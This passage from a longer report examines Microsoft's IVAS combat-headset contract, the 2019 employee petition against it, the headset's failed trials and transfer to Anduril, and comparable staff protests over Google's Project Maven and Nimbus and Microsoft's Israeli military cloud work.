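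Defenders of supplying the military also argue both that a company's refusal would veto an elected government's decision and that refusing is futile because another supplier would step in. These arguments conflict, because Microsoft's refusal can block the Army only if the company is hard to replace, in which case refusing is not futile. In most real cases, a refusal would delay the customer or leave it with a worse product, so each argument holds in part, but both cannot hold in full.

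### Does a company have to sell to be heard?

Microsoft's conduct over facial recognition is the best evidence against the argument from engagement. In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, Smith said that Microsoft would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law grounded in human rights was in force. He said it had no such sales at the time. Yet the company had plenty of influence on the debate over facial recognition while staying out of the police market. Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, quotes Matt Cagle of the American Civil Liberties Union complaining that Microsoft was promoting bills in several states that would legitimise police use of the technology.

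Supplying the military probably helps a company to be heard there. Microsoft's role as a major Pentagon contractor gave weight to a court brief that Microsoft (2026) filed in a dispute over limits on military AI. The company's lawyers wrote that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or put the country in a position where machines could start a war. They devoted far more of the brief to the costs the dispute would impose on contractors, roughly as one would expect from a supplier with contracts to protect. A company also has less bargaining power if it has promised never to withhold its technology.

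Smith's argument is also hard to reconcile with Nadella's. If military policy belongs to elected institutions, it is odd for a company to sell to the military to gain more influence over that policy than other citizens have. Moriarty and Hussain (2018), in *Accountable to Whom?*, would remove corporations from policymaking roles of this kind altogether. They want companies to be "functionaries" that answer to the public, not "supervising authorities" that hold others to account. Their view supports Nadella's deference but leaves little room for Smith's engagement. Microsoft could reasonably offer technical advice and leave the decisions to others, but it would not need a contract to build weapons to do so.

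### Microsoft's own refusals

Less than two months after Nadella's interview, Smith told an audience at Stanford University about customers that Microsoft had turned away. VOA's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software* carries the Reuters account. One of those refusals and two later decisions are difficult to reconcile with a rule against withholding technology from democratic institutions:

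| Date | Customer | Use | Microsoft's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported April 2019 | A California law enforcement agency | Scanning the face of everyone officers pulled over | Refused, because errors would lead officers to hold innocent women and minorities disproportionately |
| Reported April 2019 | The capital of a country rated "not free" by the nonprofit Freedom House | Facial recognition on cameras across the city | Refused, because it would suppress freedom of assembly |
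| Reported April 2019 | An American prison | Facial recognition inside the prison | Accepted, because the setting was limited and safety would improve |
| June 2020 | All US police departments | Facial recognition | No sales until a national law is in force |
| September 2025 | A unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense | Storing intercepted phone calls | Stopped some services, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians |

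The prison sale fits Nadella's rule. The only refusal that clearly fits it is the one concerning the "not free" capital, since he promised nothing to undemocratic governments. The California refusal is harder to reconcile with the rule because the agency was part of a democratic state, and Microsoft overruled its judgement about how to police.

Microsoft could reply that the software was defective. VOA reports that the software's developers had trained it mostly on pictures of white men, and a company may surely decline to sell a product that doesn't work properly. That explains the California decision but not the 2020 policy, which Smith tied to the passage of a law rather than to better accuracy.

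A better reply is that law already governs the armed forces, while no national law governed police use of facial recognition. On this view, a company should defer where elected institutions have made rules and may withhold its technology where they have not. This principle is sensible and close to Smith's statement in 2018 that the need for government leadership did not absolve companies of their own ethical responsibilities. But the company still has to judge whether the existing law is good enough. Smith had also named augmented reality among the technologies raising new questions about warfare, so he could not easily treat the law on IVAS as settled.

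The Israeli decision is the hardest to explain away because it concerned an elected government's defence ministry. Smith wrote that Microsoft had applied its rule against mass surveillance "in every country around the world" for more than two decades. If so, the rule was already in force when Nadella spoke in Barcelona, and his promise had an unstated exception. In practice, Microsoft supplies democracies by default but reserves the right to judge particular uses. That policy is defensible, but it is inconsistent with the third premise.

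### Talent mobility and finished work

Smith's offer to help dissenters find other jobs in the company resembles how some states treat conscientious objectors, excusing them from fighting but giving them no special say in whether the war goes ahead. For work that has yet to begin, this is a reasonable compromise, because engineers can avoid work that troubles their conscience and the company can keep its contract without either having to persuade the other.

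Letting engineers change teams spares them further military work, but it does not undo what they have already contributed. Someone who spent 2017 improving head tracking for surgeons and architects could move to the Xbox team in 2019, and the tracking would still go into the combat headset. The transfer may be enough for an engineer who objects only to working on a weapon directly, but not for one who objects to having helped at all.

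Engineers can reasonably ask for notice before their work is put to military use, but a veto would go too far. Thousands of people contribute to a product like HoloLens, and if each could forbid new uses, any one of them could block its use by a hospital as easily as by an army. Employees also generally accept, when they take the job, that the company will own what they make. A company could tell engineers before they start whether it is willing to sell the product for combat, and tell them again before it signs a contract that changes the product's purpose. It could also publish rules on permitted uses and apply them to future customers. These steps would leave decisions about defence with the elected government. They would have required Microsoft to tell its staff about IVAS earlier than it did, perhaps in confidence during the bidding.

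### Refusing a customer and selling on conditions

A company that objects to a military use can refuse the customer, or it can supply the customer and exclude that use by contract. Nadella's conclusion rules out refusing the customer but not setting conditions, because a government that buys on conditions still gets the technology and has agreed to the terms. Smith gave a good reason to prefer conditions in July 2018, when he wrote that an agency doing something objectionable today may do something laudable tomorrow. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a similar position in the 2026 dispute over such conditions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he accepted that the Department of War makes military decisions but kept his company's limits.

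Some critics think it is more undemocratic for a company to set conditions on military use than to refuse a contract. A company that refuses leaves the military free to use another supplier's product as it likes, but a condition restricts what the military may do. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, argues that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, and that the supplier would gain a say in those decisions. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, calls the practice "reverse regulation". He adds that a new chief executive could quietly drop the conditions, and that legislators will feel less pressure to act while a contract already seems to limit military use.

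These are good reasons to want legislation, which *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Schneier on Security, 2026) also proposes. They are weaker reasons to forbid companies from setting conditions in the meantime. A condition binds the government only if officials accept it, and those officials answer to voters. Gantt is right that voters cannot judge terms they never hear about, but the parties could publish them. Luckey's objection applies mainly to conditions the supplier would have to interpret during a military operation. It is much weaker against leaving out a function, such as the automatic identification of human targets, before delivery.

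The employees in 2019 wanted Microsoft to stop making weapons for anyone, but they did not ask it to stop selling the Army ordinary software. Nadella answered as though they had asked him to refuse the Army as a customer. Microsoft could have declined to connect a headset to a rifle sight and kept supplying the Army with Windows and standard headsets, without withholding anything it already sold.

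## Did the petition affect the contract, and what ended it?

No public evidence shows that the petition affected the size, pace or end of the IVAS contract. Years after the protest, the Army dropped the headset because soldiers did better with the equipment they already had, and Microsoft handed the work to another company after losing a lot of money on HoloLens itself.

### The $22 billion agreement

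Microsoft made its first delivery on schedule, a month after the petition. By October 2020 soldiers were testing a ruggedised version at Fort Pickett. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon allowed the Army that December to buy up to 10,000 headsets, on condition that it fixed the problems found in the latest tests.

On 26 March 2021 the Army and Microsoft entered a fixed-price production agreement with a ceiling of $21.88 billion. The Congressional Research Service and Task & Purpose's news report *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them* (June 2026) attach that figure to the 2018 award, but the primary documents show that it dates from 2021. Breaking Defense's *IVAS* (2021) reproduces the Army's statement, which gives the date, agreement number and ceiling. The date also appears in *IVAS Production Contract Award* (2021), a press release from PEO Soldier, the Army office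 that ran the program. Washington Technology's *Microsoft, Army move on $22B headset production contract* (2021) describes a new contract, separate from the $480 million prototype deal. During the protest, Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’* had put the contract at $479 million.

The agreement let the Army order headsets, spare parts and engineering work for five years, with options for up to five more years of support. The Army did not promise to spend up to the ceiling, and neither side announced a minimum.

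Even so, the agreement is the best evidence that the petition had little influence on management. After two years to consider its employees' objections, Microsoft accepted a deal potentially worth 45 times as much as the one they had asked it to cancel.

### What soldiers made of the headset

The Army meant to design IVAS around its users and surveyed soldiers after major tests, but it never decided how favourable their answers had to be before production could start. Program officials told auditors from the DoD Office of Inspector General that soldiers would not use IVAS unless they loved it. The office's April 2022 audit criticised the Army for not setting a threshold and warned that it could waste up to $21.88 billion on a system that soldiers might not want to use.

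An assistant secretary of the Army rightly called the $21.88 billion figure misleading, because it was a ten-year ceiling that included possible sales to other services and foreign militaries. He also said that soldiers had been slow to accept night-vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced horses. This defence is weaker, because it could be used to excuse a bad headset as well as an unfamiliar one. The Army and the inspector general never agreed on a minimum level of soldier acceptance, and the inspector general left all three of the audit's recommendations open.

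Two months later an infantry company tested IVAS 1.0 at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. The soldiers carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with their usual equipment, and shot on three live-fire ranges with each, by day and by night. DOT&E reported that the company was more successful in its missions without IVAS. On the range where soldiers moved and fired in pairs, those wearing the headset hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them.

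Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headaches, eye strain, nausea, dizziness or neck strain. Of those who felt discomfort, more than 80% had symptoms in less than three hours, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). The program was meant to let soldiers see the enemy first, but they complained that they saw poorly in low light, had difficulty shooting and could not tell friend from foe. "The devices would have gotten us killed," one tester said in an Army report quoted in Business Insider's *Microsoft lost billions of dollars on HoloLens* (2024). The tester was referring to light from the goggles, which could reveal a soldier's position.

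Congress had doubts about the program even before the Fort Bragg test, and cut its funding three years in a row. Janes (2022) reported the second cut, and Thubron reported the third in *Congress refuses Army request to spend $400 million on Microsoft HoloLens-based headsets*.

| Budget year | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Cut IVAS funding by $230 million |
| 2022 | Cut $394 million from a request for $854 million, and froze $350 million until the Army finished operational testing |
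| 2023 | Refused $400 million for 6,900 headsets, and gave $40 million toward a new version |

Senate appropriators cited "software, hardware, and user-acceptance challenges" to explain their position on the 2023 budget, Defense Daily reported. The testers and auditors had found the same problems.

### The redesign and Microsoft's exit

After Fort Bragg, the Army decided to take 5,000 headsets of version 1.0 and 5,000 of version 1.1, which had a better low-light sensor. It reserved full production for the redesigned version 1.2, which it ordered from Microsoft on 20 December 2022. The new version was to have a slimmer display, a counterweight for comfort and more reliable software, according to the U.S. Army's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System 1.2 development task order awarded* (2023).

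The headset was also expensive. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Army requested $255 million for 3,162 of the new headsets in its 2025 budget, or about $80,000 each. The commercial HoloLens 2 had gone on sale for $3,500. An Army spokesperson told Task & Purpose in 2026 that version 1.2 had sufficiently improved low-light performance and reliability but was "unaffordable to produce at scale".

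GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) disputes the first half of that claim, finding that version 1.2 had not adequately dealt with poor low-light performance or the weight on the helmet. The Army cancelled an operational assessment, planned for April 2025, that might have settled the matter.

Meanwhile, Microsoft was losing interest in headsets and moving its investment to AI. It had sold only about 300,000 HoloLens devices in seven years, according to a market research estimate in Fortune (2024). Business Insider reported that Microsoft scrapped plans for a third HoloLens in 2022 and then began to break up the team through a reorganisation and later layoffs. A person with direct knowledge of the finances put the total losses at more than $5 billion.

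Microsoft kept insisting that IVAS would continue. In June 2024 it said it would put more resources into the program despite a new round of layoffs, according to Breaking Defense (2024). By October, sources were telling Business Insider that most of the engineering and business talent had left for other projects, and that Microsoft was making only small updates, at the military's expense. Microsoft had by then confirmed that it would stop making the HoloLens 2, but a spokesperson said it remained "fully committed" to IVAS.

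Four months later, on 11 February 2025, Microsoft (2025) and the arms company Anduril announced that Anduril would take over production and all future development of the headset. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Stepping Away from HoloLens Mixed Reality Hardware* (2025) reported the move as part of Microsoft's wider withdrawal from HoloLens hardware. Microsoft asked the Army that month for a novation, which replaces one party to a contract with another, and the Army approved it in April. According to DOT&E, the Army also stopped testing and producing IVAS in April and dropped its plans to field it.

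GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (June 2026) estimated the program's cost at $1.8 billion, about 8% of the 2021 ceiling. Nearly 10,000 headsets were to go into storage, although the Army might use some for testing. In its annual assessment the following month, GAO called the headsets obsolete and said the Army could not update or reuse their components.

A few of the roughly 400 version 1.2 prototypes were used on a real mission. Soldiers told Task & Purpose in August 2025 that they were wearing IVAS headsets on patrols along the Mexican border, in coordination with border patrol agents, and the Army later confirmed that it had used version 1.2 there. Microsoft employees would probably have objected to this use, since their protests had begun in 2018 over immigration enforcement.

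### Weighing the causes

GAO mostly blames the way the Army bought the headset. The Army produced versions 1.0 and 1.1 with little evidence from realistic testing, and never ran an operational test of 1.1. GAO also thinks the Pentagon rewards officials for committing money quickly, before they know whether a product will work. Task & Purpose quotes Carmen Malone, an assistant inspector general at the Pentagon, who told a House hearing in June 2026 that the Army's fast-moving requirements had led it to adopt "immature technologies".

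Officials could see this risk early. In June 2020, GAO reported that IVAS depended on 15 critical technologies and that its two-year schedule was aggressive. The Pentagon's research and engineering office rated the technical risk as high. The Army still went into production nine months after the GAO report.

Microsoft's retreat probably explains why the contract changed hands when it did, and perhaps why version 1.2 was not better. It is less convincing as the root cause, because soldiers had already rejected the headset in 2022, when Microsoft was only starting to dismantle the team. In December 2023, well before Microsoft confirmed the end of the HoloLens 2, the Army also first met with companies interested in a successor. Congress's cuts reduced the number of headsets the Army could buy, but legislators were reacting to existing faults.

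### Did the protest slow the work?

The petition could still have indirectly harmed the contract if engineers had left the team or refused to join it, but no public report links a resignation, an unfilled job or a late delivery to the protest.

The closest thing to such evidence is a wave of departures about three years later. ChannelNews' *Mass Microsoft Exodus As Employees Quit*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that around 100 people had left an augmented-reality team of roughly 1,500 over the previous year. At least 40 of them had gone to Meta, and former employees described offers of double their salary, which is reason enough to leave even without any objection to the Army.

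Morale was poor by then. Road to VR's *Microsoft Braces for Negative Field Tests of Military HoloLens* includes a message attributed to the head of the division, who called himself "so demoralized, so broken". The article describes delays, quality problems and an internal argument over whether HoloLens should serve consumers or businesses, but it does not mention a revolt over weapons.

This silence is fairly good evidence against a large effect but poor evidence against a small one. Auditors examine tests and budgets, and would not normally ask why an engineer had turned down a job. Microsoft has not published how many people used Smith's offer to move to other work, so a dozen transfers could have escaped notice. If the team had lost enough staff to delay the headset by months, reporters would probably have heard about it, given how much Microsoft's employees leaked to them about the team's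 other troubles.

### Why the failure does not vindicate the petition

The Army stopped because the headset did not help soldiers enough. The signers had wanted Microsoft to stop for a different reason, that the headset would help soldiers kill. If IVAS had worked, the Army would probably have equipped more than 100,000 soldiers with it, and nothing the employees did in 2019 would have prevented that. The soldiers who tested the headset did affect the contract, because their objections gave Congress a reason to withhold money.

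Microsoft's exit also did not give the employees what they had asked for. The company no longer builds the headset, which was part of their first demand. But under the February 2025 agreement, its Azure cloud became Anduril's preferred cloud service for all work on IVAS and on Anduril's AI technologies, so Microsoft could end up supporting many weapon systems.

The Army is also still pursuing the idea. Its successor program, Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), has much the same purpose, and the Army told GAO that the program would increase soldiers' lethality. Three companies hold prototype contracts. In September 2025, Anduril won $159 million and Rivet, a startup in Washington, won $195 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025). Elbit America won $120.5 million in March 2026, according to Hartley's *Elbit America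 Awarded U.S. Army Contract* (2026). The three awards total about $475 million, almost exactly the value of Microsoft's original agreement.

In late 2026 the program is still at the prototype stage. Rivet has delivered its first 70 pairs of militarised smart glasses, according to Terrill (2026), in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*. Anduril let Army Rangers try glasses it had developed with Meta and Oakley, then decided that their night-vision attachment was the wrong solution. It will deliver 170 redesigned prototypes, with tests due to start in late January or early February 2027. An Anduril executive quoted in DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) said the Army could choose a supplier and award a production contract in fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. He also saw great potential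 in letting soldiers carry frontier AI models on their bodies, which the Army had not originally asked for.

### What the transfer says about substitution

The history of IVAS supports the claim that another supplier will usually step in. Fortune (2018) reported that several military contractors had entered the bidding in 2018, as had Magic Leap. Business Insider reported that 80 companies came to an industry day for IVAS's successor. *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military* (Bort, 2025) reported that Meta, a consumer technology company like Microsoft, joined Anduril's headset work in May 2025. Any of the 40 engineers who had left Microsoft for Meta to get away from military headsets would again have had an employer that was making them.

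But the transfer is only a partial test, because Microsoft left willingly and helped its replacement. Anduril had already connected its software to IVAS and could draw on 260,000 hours of soldiers' feedback from the program, by the company's figure in Army Times. If Microsoft had cancelled in February 2019, the Army would have had no such successor and might well have lost a year or more. That delay would have made very little difference to soldiers, since the headset never became standard equipment. Another company might also have failed, because the Army was asking so much of technology that was not ready.

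Moving the work to a defence company also makes a similar protest less likely. Unlike the early HoloLens engineers, people who take a job at Anduril know from the start that their work may go into weapons. If the Microsoft employees had succeeded in 2019, they would have kept their own work out of the headset, but the project might also have gone to a workforce much less inclined to question it.

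## When has staff pressure changed a military or security deal?

Staff pressure clearly changed one deal. In 2018 Google gave up its part in Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage program, after thousands of its employees objected. Google employees later failed to stop Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Microsoft's staff had a partial success in 2025, when the company cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, although journalists probably influenced that decision more than the protesters did.

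| | IVAS (Microsoft, 2019) | Maven (Google, 2018) | Nimbus (Google, 2021–2024) | Israeli military (Microsoft, 2024–2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Cancel the contract, stop developing weapons | Cancel the contract, never build "warfare technology" | End the contract | End all contracts with Israel's military and government |
| Signers | About 250 | About 4,000 | More than 90 | More than 2,100 |
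| Share of staff | 0.2% | 4.7% | 0.06% | 0.9% |
| Other actions | Publicity | About a dozen resignations | Sit-ins | Vigil, interrupted speeches, encampment, sit-in |
| Company's response | Kept the contract | Let it expire, published AI principles | Kept the contract, dismissed about 50 people | Dismissed at least eight people, disabled some services |
| Who took over | Anduril, six years later and for other reasons | Palantir, among others | Nobody | Reportedly Amazon |
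| Did the result last? | No result | The pledge on weapons lasted until February 2025 | No result | So far, but the wider contracts continue |

The percentages are rough estimates of the signers' share of full-time staff at Microsoft, or at Google's parent company Alphabet, at about the time of each letter. Most of the counts come from organisers, and some signers may have been contractors. The Nimbus figure comes from an anonymous 2021 letter and almost certainly understates the opposition in 2024.

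### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied machine-learning software to pick out objects such as vehicles and people. Most Google employees learned of the work in March 2018, from the press or from colleagues. Google told them the software only flagged images for humans to review and was not meant for offensive use.

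By early April more than 3,100 employees had signed a protest letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Dozens of them were senior engineers, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). The total later passed 4,000, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018).

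The signers wanted Google to cancel Maven and to enforce a published policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Microsoft's employees made almost the same two demands over HoloLens ten months later. The Google employees were not reassured to hear that other people would decide what to do with the flagged images, and wrote, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties," as reproduced in Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*.

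About a dozen employees resigned in May. Academics also supported the cause. One of them, Peter Asaro, argued that a company with intimate access to billions of people's lives should not use its technology to support one country's military dominance.

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in March 2019. According to Gizmodo's account of the meeting, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google would not choose to pursue Maven again. Such direct evidence that a protest changed a decision is rare, and none exists for IVAS. Google may also have given up more than the $9 million it told staff the contract was worth. In internal emails that reached the press, executives hoped the work would grow to as much as $250 million a year.

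The employees got only part of what they asked for. Google worked on Maven until the contract ran out. In early 2019, Kent Walker, a senior executive, told staff that another company would take over the work and might use Google's ordinary cloud computing for part of it.

The Pentagon continued the project, and Palantir, a data-analysis company that openly seeks military business, became the project's best-known supplier. Palantir's Maven Smart System scans satellite and drone feeds, flags potential targets and matches them with weapons, according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business. This goes well beyond the image-flagging that Google's employees had objected to. They kept their own work out of the project but did not make the military's use of AI more cautious.

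### The AI Principles and their removal

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. Alongside seven general aims, Pichai listed four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
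- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

The second item met much of the employees' demand for a policy, but it was narrower than the ban on all "warfare technology" they had asked for. Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The sociologist Antonio Casilli had signed an academics' letter supporting the employees. In *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (Casilli, 2018), he welcomed the pledge on weapons but pointed out that military work would continue.

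Four months later the principles seemed to have some effect. On 8 October Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also said that parts of the contract required government security certifications it did not have. Google might therefore have lost anyway, so its withdrawal is weaker evidence of staff influence than the end of Maven.

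Google soon returned to Pentagon cloud contracting. The Pentagon awarded JEDI to Microsoft but cancelled it in 2021 after lengthy litigation. In December 2022 it chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle as suppliers for the replacement, a cloud program worth up to $9 billion. Google's AI Principles were still in force, so the company had evidently decided that they allowed general cloud services for the military.

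On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list of excluded uses. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In place of the list, Google promised human oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

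The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. The protesters had won a policy that Google could withdraw without anyone's consent. The new wording doesn't rule out any particular product, so an employee who objected to a weapons project would now have to argue that it broke international law. Google signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon in 2026.

### Project Nimbus

In April 2021 Israel chose Google and Amazon to supply cloud computing to its government, including its armed forces, for about $1.2 billion. That October more than 90 Google employees and more than 300 at Amazon published a letter in the Guardian asking both companies to pull out of the contract. They withheld their names because they feared retaliation. Their appeal grew into No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign supported by outside groups such as Jewish Voice for Peace.

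Google defended Nimbus by saying it handled everyday computing for Israeli ministries and was not meant for highly sensitive or classified military work related to weapons or intelligence. In April 2024 Time magazine weakened that defence by reporting on a draft contract under which Google would bill Israel's defence ministry more than $1 million for consulting.

On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. In Sunnyvale they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, Greene's successor as head of the cloud business. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all by the campaign's count. The organisers said some of those dismissed had only been standing nearby, while Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disrupting its offices. Pichai told the remaining staff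 that the workplace was not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics.

Google had dismissed nobody for signing the Maven letter, which, unlike the sit-ins, didn't stop an executive from using his office. But the sit-ins came after two and a half years in which letters had achieved nothing.

A quieter protest at Google DeepMind was no more successful. In May 2024 about 200 people, roughly 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter asking it to end its work with military organisations. About the same share of staff had signed over Maven, but the DeepMind letter came from a single division. Google removed the pledge on weapons in February 2025, nine months after the DeepMind letter.

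Google's AI Principles were in force throughout the Nimbus protests but did not help the employees much. They ruled out certain products and purposes but no customers, and general-purpose cloud computing is not a weapon. The employees would have had to show that Israel was using the service for something the principles prohibited, which outsiders and most insiders could not check.

Google may also have given up the power to act on such evidence. In October 2025 the Guardian reported, based on Israeli government documents, that the Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon from suspending service even if Israel breaks their standard terms. If so, Google could not easily have suspended services as Microsoft had a month earlier.

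### No Azure for Apartheid

The protests at Microsoft began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel went to war in Gaza. At first employees mostly wanted the company to take a public position, and more than 1,000 signed a petition asking it to call for a ceasefire. In November 2023 Microsoft stopped employees from posting in a message channel that reached all 400,000 employees and vendors, according to AURDIP's *Microsoft faces growing unrest over role in Israel's war on Gaza*, a Guardian reprint. By mid-2024 some of the organisers had turned to the company's business with the Israeli military and formed No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud service.

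No Azure for Apartheid's public petition, *Microsoft*, demands that Microsoft end every Azure contract with Israel's military and government, disclose its ties to them and submit to an independent audit, call for a ceasefire, and protect employees who speak up for Palestinians. The first demand is much broader than anything the HoloLens signers asked for, because it would exclude a customer regardless of how it used the product.

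Microsoft dismissed two of the organisers, Abdo Mohamed and Hossam Nasr, on 24 October 2024, hours after they held a lunchtime vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. O'Brien (2024) reports in *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* that the event was unauthorised, but the group says it followed the company's charity campaign rules.

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military had used AI models from Microsoft and OpenAI in a program to select bombing targets. Fortune (2025) reported that more than a dozen employees asked on an internal forum whether Microsoft was breaking its own principles. That month Microsoft ejected five employees from a meeting with Nadella for protesting. Two employees lost their jobs in April after interrupting the company's 50th-anniversary celebration, according to a second Fortune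 report (2025). In May an engineer interrupted Nadella's keynote at the annual developer conference.

Microsoft gave its first substantial answer to the protests on 15 May 2025, about a year and a half after they began. The protests had led to an inquiry, and the company announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence to date that the Israeli military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025).

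### The stored phone calls

The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call jointly reported on 6 August 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The unit's own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Nadella in late 2021, and Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build a separate, secured area within Azure that could hold the calls of almost everyone.

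By July 2025 Microsoft was holding 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equal to roughly 200 million hours of audio, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. Some of it may not have belonged to Unit 8200. The Guardian later reported that the intercepted calls took up as much as 8,000 terabytes. Three intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, while several others said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

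Microsoft replied that it had not known about the surveillance, that it had been helping the unit with cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. On 15 August it commissioned a second review, from Covington & Burling. Protesters camped at its headquarters a few days later, and on 26 August some of them occupied Brad Smith's office. Microsoft dismissed four employees that week, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel*. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit in Israel's defence ministry.

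### Who or what changed Microsoft's mind

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the decision. In Progressive International's *How Microsoft Workers Helped Halt a Major Contract With the Israeli Military* (2025), reprinted from The Nation, Maximillian Alvarez calls it a direct concession to the workers' campaign, but acknowledges that it could not have happened without the reporters. IHRB says that outside journalism and the legal review led Microsoft to act, not staff criticism or whistle-blowing.

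The timing suggests that the journalists influenced Microsoft more than the protests did. Microsoft opened its second review nine days after the investigation appeared and before the encampment or the sit-in, so those protests cannot have caused it. The staff campaign had also been pressing the company for a long time before the investigation, and Microsoft had cleared itself. Smith thanked the Guardian in his message to staff, saying that its sources had information Microsoft could not obtain without breaching its customers' privacy. The Guardian reported that the decision "results directly" from its work, in a story the Irish Examiner carried as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. That claim is probably right, although the newspaper has an interest in making it.

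Journalism alone was not enough, however. In February, the Associated Press had reported on the use of Microsoft's AI to choose bombing targets, arguably a graver matter than storing phone calls, and Microsoft withdrew nothing. The main difference in August was that the reporters had documents describing a specific use that Microsoft's terms forbade. Its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians but do not clearly prohibit military targeting.

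The terms of service gave Microsoft a reason to act without taking a position on the war, and they determined which services it would cut. According to Microsoft, the ministry was a commercial customer bound by the acceptable use policy and the AI code of conduct, although the company also gave Israel limited emergency support outside its standard agreements in the weeks after the October 2023 attack. Microsoft invited the ministry to show that its use complied with the terms, and it could cut off the services without a court order or a new law. Smith could also present the decision as enforcing an old rule, although the protesters understandably saw it as a concession.

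The HoloLens signers had asked for this kind of rule in 2019, though they had wanted theirs to exclude weapons. The case supports their belief that such a policy can restrain a military customer, but also their doubts about leaving enforcement to the company. IPJC (2026), a faith-based investor group, pointed out in a shareholder proposal that the Guardian had discovered the misuse and that Microsoft's own human rights checks had missed it.

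This may be partly because Microsoft's staff in Israel did not tell headquarters what they knew. Some of the people managing projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. In *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel’s use of its tech* (Davies and Abraham, 2026), the Guardian reported that senior figures at Microsoft worried that some of these employees had not been fully open, and that the inquiry had looked into their conflicting loyalties. These employees seem to have favoured the customer, whereas accounts of staff pressure usually assume that staff oppose military work.

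The protesters' contribution is harder to establish. Anna Hattle, one of the four employees dismissed in August, points out that Microsoft published its May statement on the same afternoon that workers delivered their petition, and that Smith held a press conference within hours of the sit-in. This timing suggests that the campaign could get management's attention, as the HoloLens petition had. But the May statement rejected the protesters' claims, and Microsoft must have completed the review behind it before the petition arrived.

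The campaign's indirect effects were probably larger. Microsoft acknowledges that it heard concerns from employees, shareholders and the public before its first review. That review produced the embarrassing finding that Microsoft had to correct in August. By then the protests had also made Microsoft's Israeli business well known, so a new disclosure was bound to get attention. The organisers said more than 200 employees had pledged not to work on support requests from the Israeli military, but no public evidence shows that this disrupted the service.

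IHRB overlooks the part that whistle-blowing by employees probably played. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, so at least some people inside the company must have talked. None of the reporters has said whether these people were involved in No Azure for Apartheid, and they may well not have been. Still, a few employees with access to the right files probably did more to change Microsoft's decision than a petition with 2,100 signatures.

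Investors had little influence at that stage. In July 2025, 60 shareholders asked Microsoft to examine how it monitors customers who misuse its AI. Together they held $80 million in shares, about 0.002% of the company. Their request had an effect later, when shareholders voted on it at the December annual meeting. Institutional Shareholder Services, a proxy adviser whose recommendations many large funds follow, backed it, which GeekWire called rare for a first-time proposal. It failed with 26.34% of the votes, by Microsoft's official count, but that was a substantial protest by the standards of such proposals. The vote came more than two months after the cut-off, so it could have influenced only the reforms that followed.

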